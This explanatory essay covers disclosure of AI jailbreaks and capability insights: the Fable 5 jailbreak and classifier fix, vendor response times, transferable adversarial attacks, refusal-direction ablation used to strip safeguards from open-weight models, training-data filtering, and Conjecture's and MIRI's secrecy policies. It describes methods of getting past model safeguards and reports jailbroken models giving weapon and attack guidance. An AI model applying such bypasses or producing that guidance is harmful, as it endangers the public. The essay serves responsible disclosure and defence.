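A report about Fable 5 shows how differently two organisations can judge the same jailbreak. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Amazon researchers got around its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

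Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling models over such narrow findings would stop nearly all releases, since no company can yet prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but the comparison with other models is a good reason to think the jailbreak gave attackers little new.

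The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique. The government lifted its controls on 30 June. The classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Blocking 99% of attempts may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are not independent, and the company may notice the pattern and close the account. Anthropic also says the information that still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

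### How quickly developers respond

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the public cannot tell how quickly companies respond to jailbreaks, so the evidence consists of individual cases. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that emails to Anthropic's safety address in April and May got no meaningful feedback, whereas OpenAI replied within days to a report sent through its form.

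In June 2025, *Whisper Leak* (2025) notified 28 providers of language models about a security flaw that could leak private information. OpenAI and xAI had fixed it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The paper came out in November.

Those fixes took roughly two to four months, compared with a median of 44 days for outside reports to Chrome in 2025, according to *SoK*. A flaw in how providers send data may be harder to fix than a typical browser bug, and one case is weak evidence of the usual speed. But the replies suggest that someone who reports a problem to many companies should expect some to do nothing, even if it fits the ordinary definition of a security flaw.

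### Whether fixes last

Published jailbreaks tend to become less effective over time. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 methods on 12 models and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models, especially within the same model family. Larger models could still be more vulnerable to complicated prompts because they were better at following them. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) also found that a jailbreak reported to developers was much weaker against a newer model but still partly worked.

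Neither study can separate the effect of the reports from general improvements in safety training. Blocking one jailbreak may also leave many others working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. They still disagree with Google's view that fixing such problems requires long-term work, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. If so, a report can help a developer block more than the single prompt it contains.

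### One jailbreak, several companies

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had used open-weight models to develop automated attacks, which also worked on commercial models whose weights they had never seen. They shared preliminary results with the affected companies before publishing.

They then released the full method, arguing that it was straightforward, that similar techniques had appeared in the research literature, and that any determined team would eventually have found it. They expected companies to block the published examples but doubted that anyone knew how to solve the underlying problem. Advance notice was still useful because it let the companies stop readers from copying those examples. But a much longer embargo would have had no obvious end, since nobody was close to a complete fix.

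Companies that receive a report do not normally pass it on, so the finder has to contact each one. This takes long enough that a volunteer may well give up after the first. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

At a 2024 workshop, researchers and security experts called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share information about flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. In March 2025 Longpre and others developed these ideas in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They argued that companies could not rely on their own testing, and that the means of reporting AI flaws lagged far behind those in software security.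 They wanted a standard report and agreed rules for testers, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for telling everyone affected by a flaw.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a shared coordination centre could work. People who found flaws would tag their reports, and organisations would subscribe to the relevant tags. For example, Meta might receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model, while a government agency might receive reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity.

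HackerOne says its AI safe harbour follows recommendations that include those in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns a finder's answers into a standard report. The finder has to fill in only six fields. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The finder can download the report without giving a name and then choose who should receive it.

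FLARE-AI can also send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This would give volunteers an intermediary like the one software researchers already have. But at its launch the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its developers have tested it with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. For now, volunteers can most dependably use it to write one good report that they can send to each company.

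### The 2024 proposal for a government coordinator

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), would have had developers and outside researchers report dangerous abilities in AI systems to a US government coordinator. Such abilities included helping people to make weapons or attack computer networks, and they were to be reported even when the safeguards were working as intended. The coordinator would pass the important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defences before the abilities became public.

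In one of the proposal's two worked examples, someone improves an open-source biological design tool enough to help people design pathogens. Governments use the reports to follow the progress and gradually develop countermeasures. Early warning would be especially useful in this case because developers might not be able to withdraw an open-source tool.

The proposal built on a reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress has not created the coordinator. Narrower arrangements have since appeared. An executive order of 2 June 2026 established a clearinghouse through which federal agencies share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information about flaws in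 their models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to publish how much they use this arrangement. They also want an independent organisation to accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them consistently, notify every affected company and pay the finder. Such an organisation would help the volunteer more than an agreement between companies, which is useful only if the first company to receive the report passes it on.

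### When nobody can fix the model

None of these systems would have done much about a finding published in 2024. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues, showed that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended on a simple internal feature. Someone with a model's weights could use the finding to remove most of its refusals cheaply.

The researchers described the work on a public forum in April and released the paper in June. Within weeks, hobbyists were using the technique to make models without safeguards and sharing them on Hugging Face. The original developers could not patch the copies already in circulation.

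Arditi and colleagues argued that people already knew how to strip the safeguards from open-weight models by retraining them, so the new method lowered the barrier only slightly. They also thought researchers and policymakers needed to understand how fragile the safeguards were. The first argument is reasonable for capable attackers, who can retrain a model quickly and cheaply. It is less convincing for hobbyists, who were quick to adopt the new method because it was easier.

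It is hard to say how much harm this did. Many of the hobbyists wanted models that refused fewer innocent requests, and some would have retrained their models anyway. Withholding the result might have delayed them, but it would also have hidden a weakness from people who were deciding whether to release more powerful open-weight models.

### When to publish a jailbreak

Software researchers can usually cite a deadline such as Project Zero's 90 days, but jailbreaks have no equivalent. Someone who joins the private bounties at OpenAI or Anthropic has to wait for the company's permission to publish, which may never come. Anthropic's cyber programme lets finders publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. A volunteer who reports a jailbreak by email should propose a publication date in the first message, as the linux-distros mailing list requires, in case nobody replies.

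Some people publish their findings right away. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted on X that they had got it to give useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. The post included screenshots and what Pliny said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems.

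People who favour immediate publication have some good arguments. Publishing a jailbreak shows users and policymakers that the safeguards are weak, which a confidential bounty can keep secret even after the flaw is fixed. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with its product. On the forum Hacker News, critics of OpenAI's biology bounty complained that participants cannot appeal if the company rejects their report, and that people outside the programme have no responsible way to disclose a jailbreak.

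Publicity can also make companies act. Anthropic opened its cyber programme after the government's intervention over Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure explains why it is so much more open than the weapons programme.

They nevertheless oppose posting powerful jailbreaks openly, because people could use them to collect dangerous information before the company responds, and blocking the jailbreak later would not take that information back. This matters a great deal if the jailbreak yields instructions for making a chemical weapon, but hardly at all if it only makes a chatbot swear. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

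For serious cases, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. A volunteer who has signed no agreement can follow the same rule by publishing a post that names the affected models, the kind of harm and the date of each report, but leaves out the prompt. Attackers would still learn that a weakness exists, but most will already have assumed this when simple public techniques yield dozens of universal jailbreaks.

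## Capability insights that nobody can patch

A volunteer who finds a jailbreak can report it to the company whose model it works on, but has nobody to tell about a capability insight. Suppose a volunteer studying why small models refuse some requests notices a change to the training procedure that produces an equally good model with 10% less computing power. No company can issue a fix because nothing is broken, and every AI developer would want to know about the change.

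The harm would also be hard to trace. People who worry about capability insights think that faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control powerful AI systems. A single 10% saving in training costs would hardly affect how much time is left. But seven such savings would more than halve the cost (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48), and none of the seven finders would have reason to think that theirs was the one that mattered.

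A group that works only on safety can still discover ways to make models more capable. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make models do what people want, and it also made the models much better products. Connor Leahy, who co-founded EleutherAI, thinks serious alignment work on current kinds of AI will almost certainly turn up ideas that increase capabilities. He suggests that models are less useful because they don't reliably do what people want, so even modest progress on alignment could make them more useful.

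### Borrowing rules from software security

During the argument over GPT-2, both sides borrowed from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped build a copy of the model, objected that software researchers often hold back a flaw for only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that lessons from software may not apply to AI.

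Publishing a piece of research can help both people who might misuse it and people trying to stop them. Which group it helps more depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other, and on whether they could apply what they read. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. How much the research helps defenders depends on whether they learn anything new from it, how many more people will look for a solution, whether a good solution is possible, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

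Shevlane and Dafoe thought software did well by these standards. Developers could often write a patch within weeks that fully solved the problem, and automatic updates delivered it to users. AI misuse more often exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice over the phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would help misuse more than prevention in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security.

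The paper covers only deliberate misuse, not wider effects such as military instability, so it deals with capability insights only in part. The last column of this table extends the paper's factors to a capability insight.

| Factor | Typical software flaw | Capability insight |
|---|---|---|
| Would others find it anyway? | Often, because finding a flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery | Large developers might; most other people would not |
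| Can readers apply it? | Easily, if an exploit comes with it | Only with enough skill and computing power |
| Does it tell defenders anything new? | Yes, it identifies one of many hidden flaws | Somewhat: it shows that progress may be faster than expected |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch | None that is specific to the insight |
| Can the defence reach everyone? | Often, through automatic updates | There is nothing to send out |

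Capability insights are most like findings in nuclear engineering. In the 1960s, a centrifuge design would have helped a country make a bomb but would not have helped a neighbouring country build a better shelter. A cheaper training method is somewhat less one-sided, because safety researchers train models too, and those with small budgets might benefit a lot.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common argument for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. If ten groups each publish because they expect the others to, they make their own prediction come true. That is a good objection, but a volunteer who holds back cannot make the other nine groups do the same.

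### The argument six years later

Software now looks less favourable to defenders than it did in 2020, because many fixes arrive slowly and attackers can use AI to write exploits. This narrows the gap between the two fields, but only because software has become harder to defend.

AI has probably widened the Goldilocks zone as well. Shevlane and Dafoe expected less capable attackers to struggle with a paper that came without code. But language models already help novices with difficult biology tasks, so they can probably also help a reader turn a training method into working code. Computing power is still a barrier. A method that cuts the cost of training a leading model by 10% doesn't let someone with one graphics card train one, so large companies would benefit first.

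Those companies may be about to find the same thing. The short lag between closed and open-weight models suggests that most advances spread fairly quickly, although it is weak evidence about any particular idea. A volunteer who keeps an ordinary training trick quiet might therefore delay its use by a few months. Withholding an unusual idea that no company was looking for would achieve more, but its finder may not recognise how important it is.

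### EleutherAI's case for releasing models

While building its public counterpart to GPT-3, EleutherAI published its reasons for releasing large language models. It argued that safety researchers with little money needed access to them, because some abilities appear only in larger models and because interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, requires the model itself and not just its answers. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study openly.

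EleutherAI thought that withholding its models would achieve very little. In its view, more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. OpenAI had estimated that it was at best about six months ahead of anyone copying it. If volunteers using donated computers could catch up, so could almost anyone with money. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought that trying to keep the technology from them was futile.

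Shevlane and Dafoe would dispute that last step. They advise considering everyone who might misuse a technology, because the most capable actors gain least from publication. EleutherAI's percentages were guesses. If less capable people cause even a fifth of the harm, it is worth making misuse harder for them.

The point about the GPT-3 paper is more convincing. But if nearly all the damage comes from the idea, a message explaining a new idea on an open chat server may matter more than the release of a model. EleutherAI examined the models carefully but left the messages to community norms.

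EleutherAI ruled out releasing a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be 50,000 times the size of the 20-billion-parameter model it released in 2022, so the example gives little guidance on a model only ten times larger than its rivals. Leahy later described a stricter practice of not releasing anything that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

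### What EleutherAI kept back

Leahy has said that EleutherAI never had a policy of releasing everything, and that during his time there members delayed or withheld a number of discoveries they considered hazardous. He did not say what these discoveries were, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were hazardous or whether others soon found the same things.

He thought the group had done remarkably well, for an open community, at not promoting every exciting result. But he also said hazardous information was tricky to handle there, and that there were obvious limits to containing it in such an open environment. Conjecture, the company he later co-founded, had security practices that he thought a volunteer community could not have adopted.

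*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* recounts that people including Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, privately warned EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control. A technical safety researcher and a non-technical colleague wrote the critique, an assessment of Conjecture, anonymously.

The same critics blame EleutherAI for helping to create another AI competitor, Stability AI. They write that its founder, Emad Mostaque, was active on the server and recruited much of his first team there. Mostaque said in 2023 that "Eleuther basically split into two", with one part working on capabilities at Stability and the other on alignment at Conjecture. A server where talented people learn to build large models can speed up AI development in this way even if its members withhold their most worrying results.

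### Filtering the training data

EleutherAI remained open after Leahy left, and some of its later work is meant to make open-weight models safer to release. In *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learns hazardous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and, for some of them, first removed documents related to dual-use biology from the training data.

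A list of key terms flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training set. One version of the filter removed every flagged document. In another, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents used in the final stage of training and restored the ones it labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training did.

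O'Brien and colleagues found limits to this protection. A filtered model can still use hazardous information that somebody puts in the prompt, and none of the defences they tested withstood that method combined with retraining. Their retraining attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors. They think obtaining good training material would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, since the research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

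The team released its models and code but withheld the documents it had filtered out, which would have given an attacker a ready-made collection. In a short risk statement, it described this as extra caution, because the material was only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. The original web data and the filtering code are public, so withholding the collection probably adds work for an attacker but doesn't make misuse impossible.

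Developers can filter virology papers out of a training set, but filtering can't contain a capability insight, such as a better training method, because the people who have read about it still know it.

### Conjecture's three levels

Leahy and two co-founders set up Conjecture, an alignment research company in London. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) deals only with information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. This includes code, techniques and theories that make training faster. Staff also had to keep quiet about using a published technique for that purpose, or even being interested in one, because this might draw other developers' attention to it.

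| Level | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| Secret | Specific people on a written list |
| Private | Members of specified groups, such as the company or another laboratory |
| Public | Everyone |

At the start of each project, its leader chose the level together with the "infohazard coordinator", Leahy, who had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. The company wanted any new technical or conceptual project that might conceivably advance capabilities to start as secret.

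Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and what they could tell others. By default, staff shared the information by talking and avoided writing it down. Any member could propose adding someone to a secret project, but the other members could object, and the coordinator had the final say.

It was harder to release information than to restrict it:

| Change | Who had to agree |
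|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every project member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Private or public to secret | The coordinator, and in most cases the project leader |
| Public to private | Staff were told to avoid this |

Conjecture was considering well-known alignment researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, as the trusted outsiders. A shorter version on its website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the requirement but doesn't name anyone.

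Conjecture counted anything on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum or EleutherAI's public Discord channels as public. Its staff therefore could not treat a chat with former colleagues in those channels as private. By the same rule, a volunteer who posts a training trick in the main Discord channel has published it, even if only three people are online.

Conjecture used simple arithmetic to explain why it kept secrets even from its own staff. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all 30 will do so. If the 30 people are instead split into six teams of five, and each team has one secret that it doesn't share with the others, each secret has a 77% chance of staying secret (0.95^5). The chance that something leaks is still 79%, but on average only 23% of the secrets get out, compared with 79% if everyone knew everything.

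An open group could copy the three levels but not the means of enforcing them. Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign confidentiality agreements and promised to dismiss anyone, including senior leaders, who deliberately leaked a secret. It also knew who worked there, whereas EleutherAI could not have listed everyone who had read a message in its main channel. EleutherAI could have appointed a coordinator, but that person would usually have learned of a finding at the same time as everyone else.

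*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* raises a different concern, that the rules concentrated power in Leahy. Only he could see all the company's work. Employees might not know that some projects existed, so they could not tell whether Conjecture was adding to the risk it wanted to reduce. The rules also bound employees more tightly than the company's leaders, who could change them whenever they liked.

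In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and he joined the campaign group ControlAI. The policy's success is hard to judge because outsiders would not normally hear about the secrets it protected.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studied the theory of alignment, adopted a broader rule four years before Conjecture. In MIRI's *2018 update* (2018), Nate Soares explained that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

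Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the worry. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so users know how large an error might be. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to spread its insights as widely as possible if they were like that. Probability theory was central to discovering the methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though the theory itself cannot. MIRI could not tell beforehand which example an insight would resemble, and finding out might take five or ten years.

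The organisation also found that worrying about publication made it harder to think. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose possible effect on capabilities they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared. Phang and colleagues observed nearly the opposite at EleutherAI, where the light-hearted tone of a public chat server made people comfortable sharing unfinished ideas. Both groups were describing a way of working they had chosen, and different people may prefer different conditions.

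MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism from outsiders, and show donors that the work deserved support. People elsewhere would also have less time to build on anything MIRI released late, and might waste effort rediscovering it. Soares still expected a significant net gain in speed.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main undisclosed project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI's leaders had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, even though the nondisclosure policy was supposed to speed it up. The project might have failed in public too, but outside researchers could then have examined it and might have spotted a flaw earlier.

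Donors were less put off than MIRI had feared and gave it more than $6 million in 2020. Most of its other research was still undisclosed by default that year. MIRI has since made policy and public communication its main priorities. Because the project failed, it doesn't show whether secrecy would have contained a dangerous insight.

### The argument over publishing alignment research

The case for withholding alignment research depends mostly on how hard it is to predict its uses. Someone who works out how a model stores facts may help others detect deception or build a more efficient model. The 2024 finding about refusals was useful both to safety researchers and to hobbyists who wanted to remove safeguards. A cautious researcher can wait a year, then publish if no danger has appeared.

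Critics of secrecy reply that alignment research is also urgent, so a year's delay matters. Conjecture itself acknowledged much of this argument. It estimated that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, valuable only when shared, and said that researchers work much better when they can ask many people about a problem. Secrecy also excludes people nobody would have thought to invite. Phang and colleagues describe people with little background in computer science who became core contributors to EleutherAI projects within weeks.

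Caution can also hold back a lot of harmless work when hazardous findings are rare. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 alignment findings would seriously advance capabilities, and that a reviewer withholds 80% of those but also 20% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would withhold 16 hazardous findings and 196 harmless ones, or about 12 harmless findings for each hazardous one. This might be justified if the hazardous findings were bad enough, but the 196 would include work that made AI safer.

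MIRI has had at least one apparent false alarm. Before publishing logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, it worried a great deal about whether the idea was dangerous. In 2018, Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using it. By MIRI's own reasoning, a use might still appear years later. But nobody can prove that an idea will never be useful, so treating every idea as dangerous until proven otherwise would leave very little to publish.

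Publication also exposes weak research. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* argues in some detail that Conjecture's public interpretability posts had little evidence and unclear hypotheses. Its criticism of the company's next research plan is much vaguer, because Conjecture withheld the details. The critics suggested that Conjecture show the plan to a small group of trusted researchers if it contained a real hazard. This would provide some scrutiny, but only from people the company trusted.

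People also disagree about how far researchers should defer to others' judgements about hazards. Conjecture's requirement for outside approval is a reasonable response to the unilateralist's curse. But everyone it was considering for this role was prominent in the same small field, and they probably shared some assumptions. They might also agree with each other no more than the iGEM reviewers did, especially about ideas whose effects may take ten years to appear.

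Deference is especially difficult when the person asking for it cannot explain the danger without revealing the finding. Others could take Soares's concern seriously, but they had no way to check it. He was open about this limitation, writing that he was trying to convey what he believed, not offering an argument that would persuade any rational person to believe it too.

Shevlane and Dafoe would prefer the field to settle its norms through a process people regard as legitimate. They also point out that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. A laboratory that can classify its own work as too dangerous to discuss escapes some of that scrutiny, even if its concern is sincere. This is a good reason to limit secrecy to particular findings where possible. MIRI would reply that nobody can tell early enough which findings need to be secret.

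### Written rules in open programmes

Published rules for handling capability insights seem to be rare. Conjecture shared its policy partly so that others would copy it. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the company later said, in about 2023, that many people had expressed support but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar. Some organisations may still have had unpublished policies, and individual hackathons, volunteer projects and forums may have had submission rules.

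More recent documents do not fill the gap for volunteers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* assumes formal teams, which volunteers rarely have. The risk statement in *Deep Ignorance* is a useful model for explaining what a team has withheld, but it covers one finished paper. A group that works in public may have discussed a finding for months before anyone writes such a statement.

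EleutherAI has published an argument for releasing models and a description of how it works in public. Neither covers what a member should do with a finding that seems too useful to developers. In its post on releasing models, EleutherAI invited anyone with concerns to send an email or discuss them in the alignment channel on its server. Someone with a capability insight would have to use email, because posting the insight in the channel would publish it.
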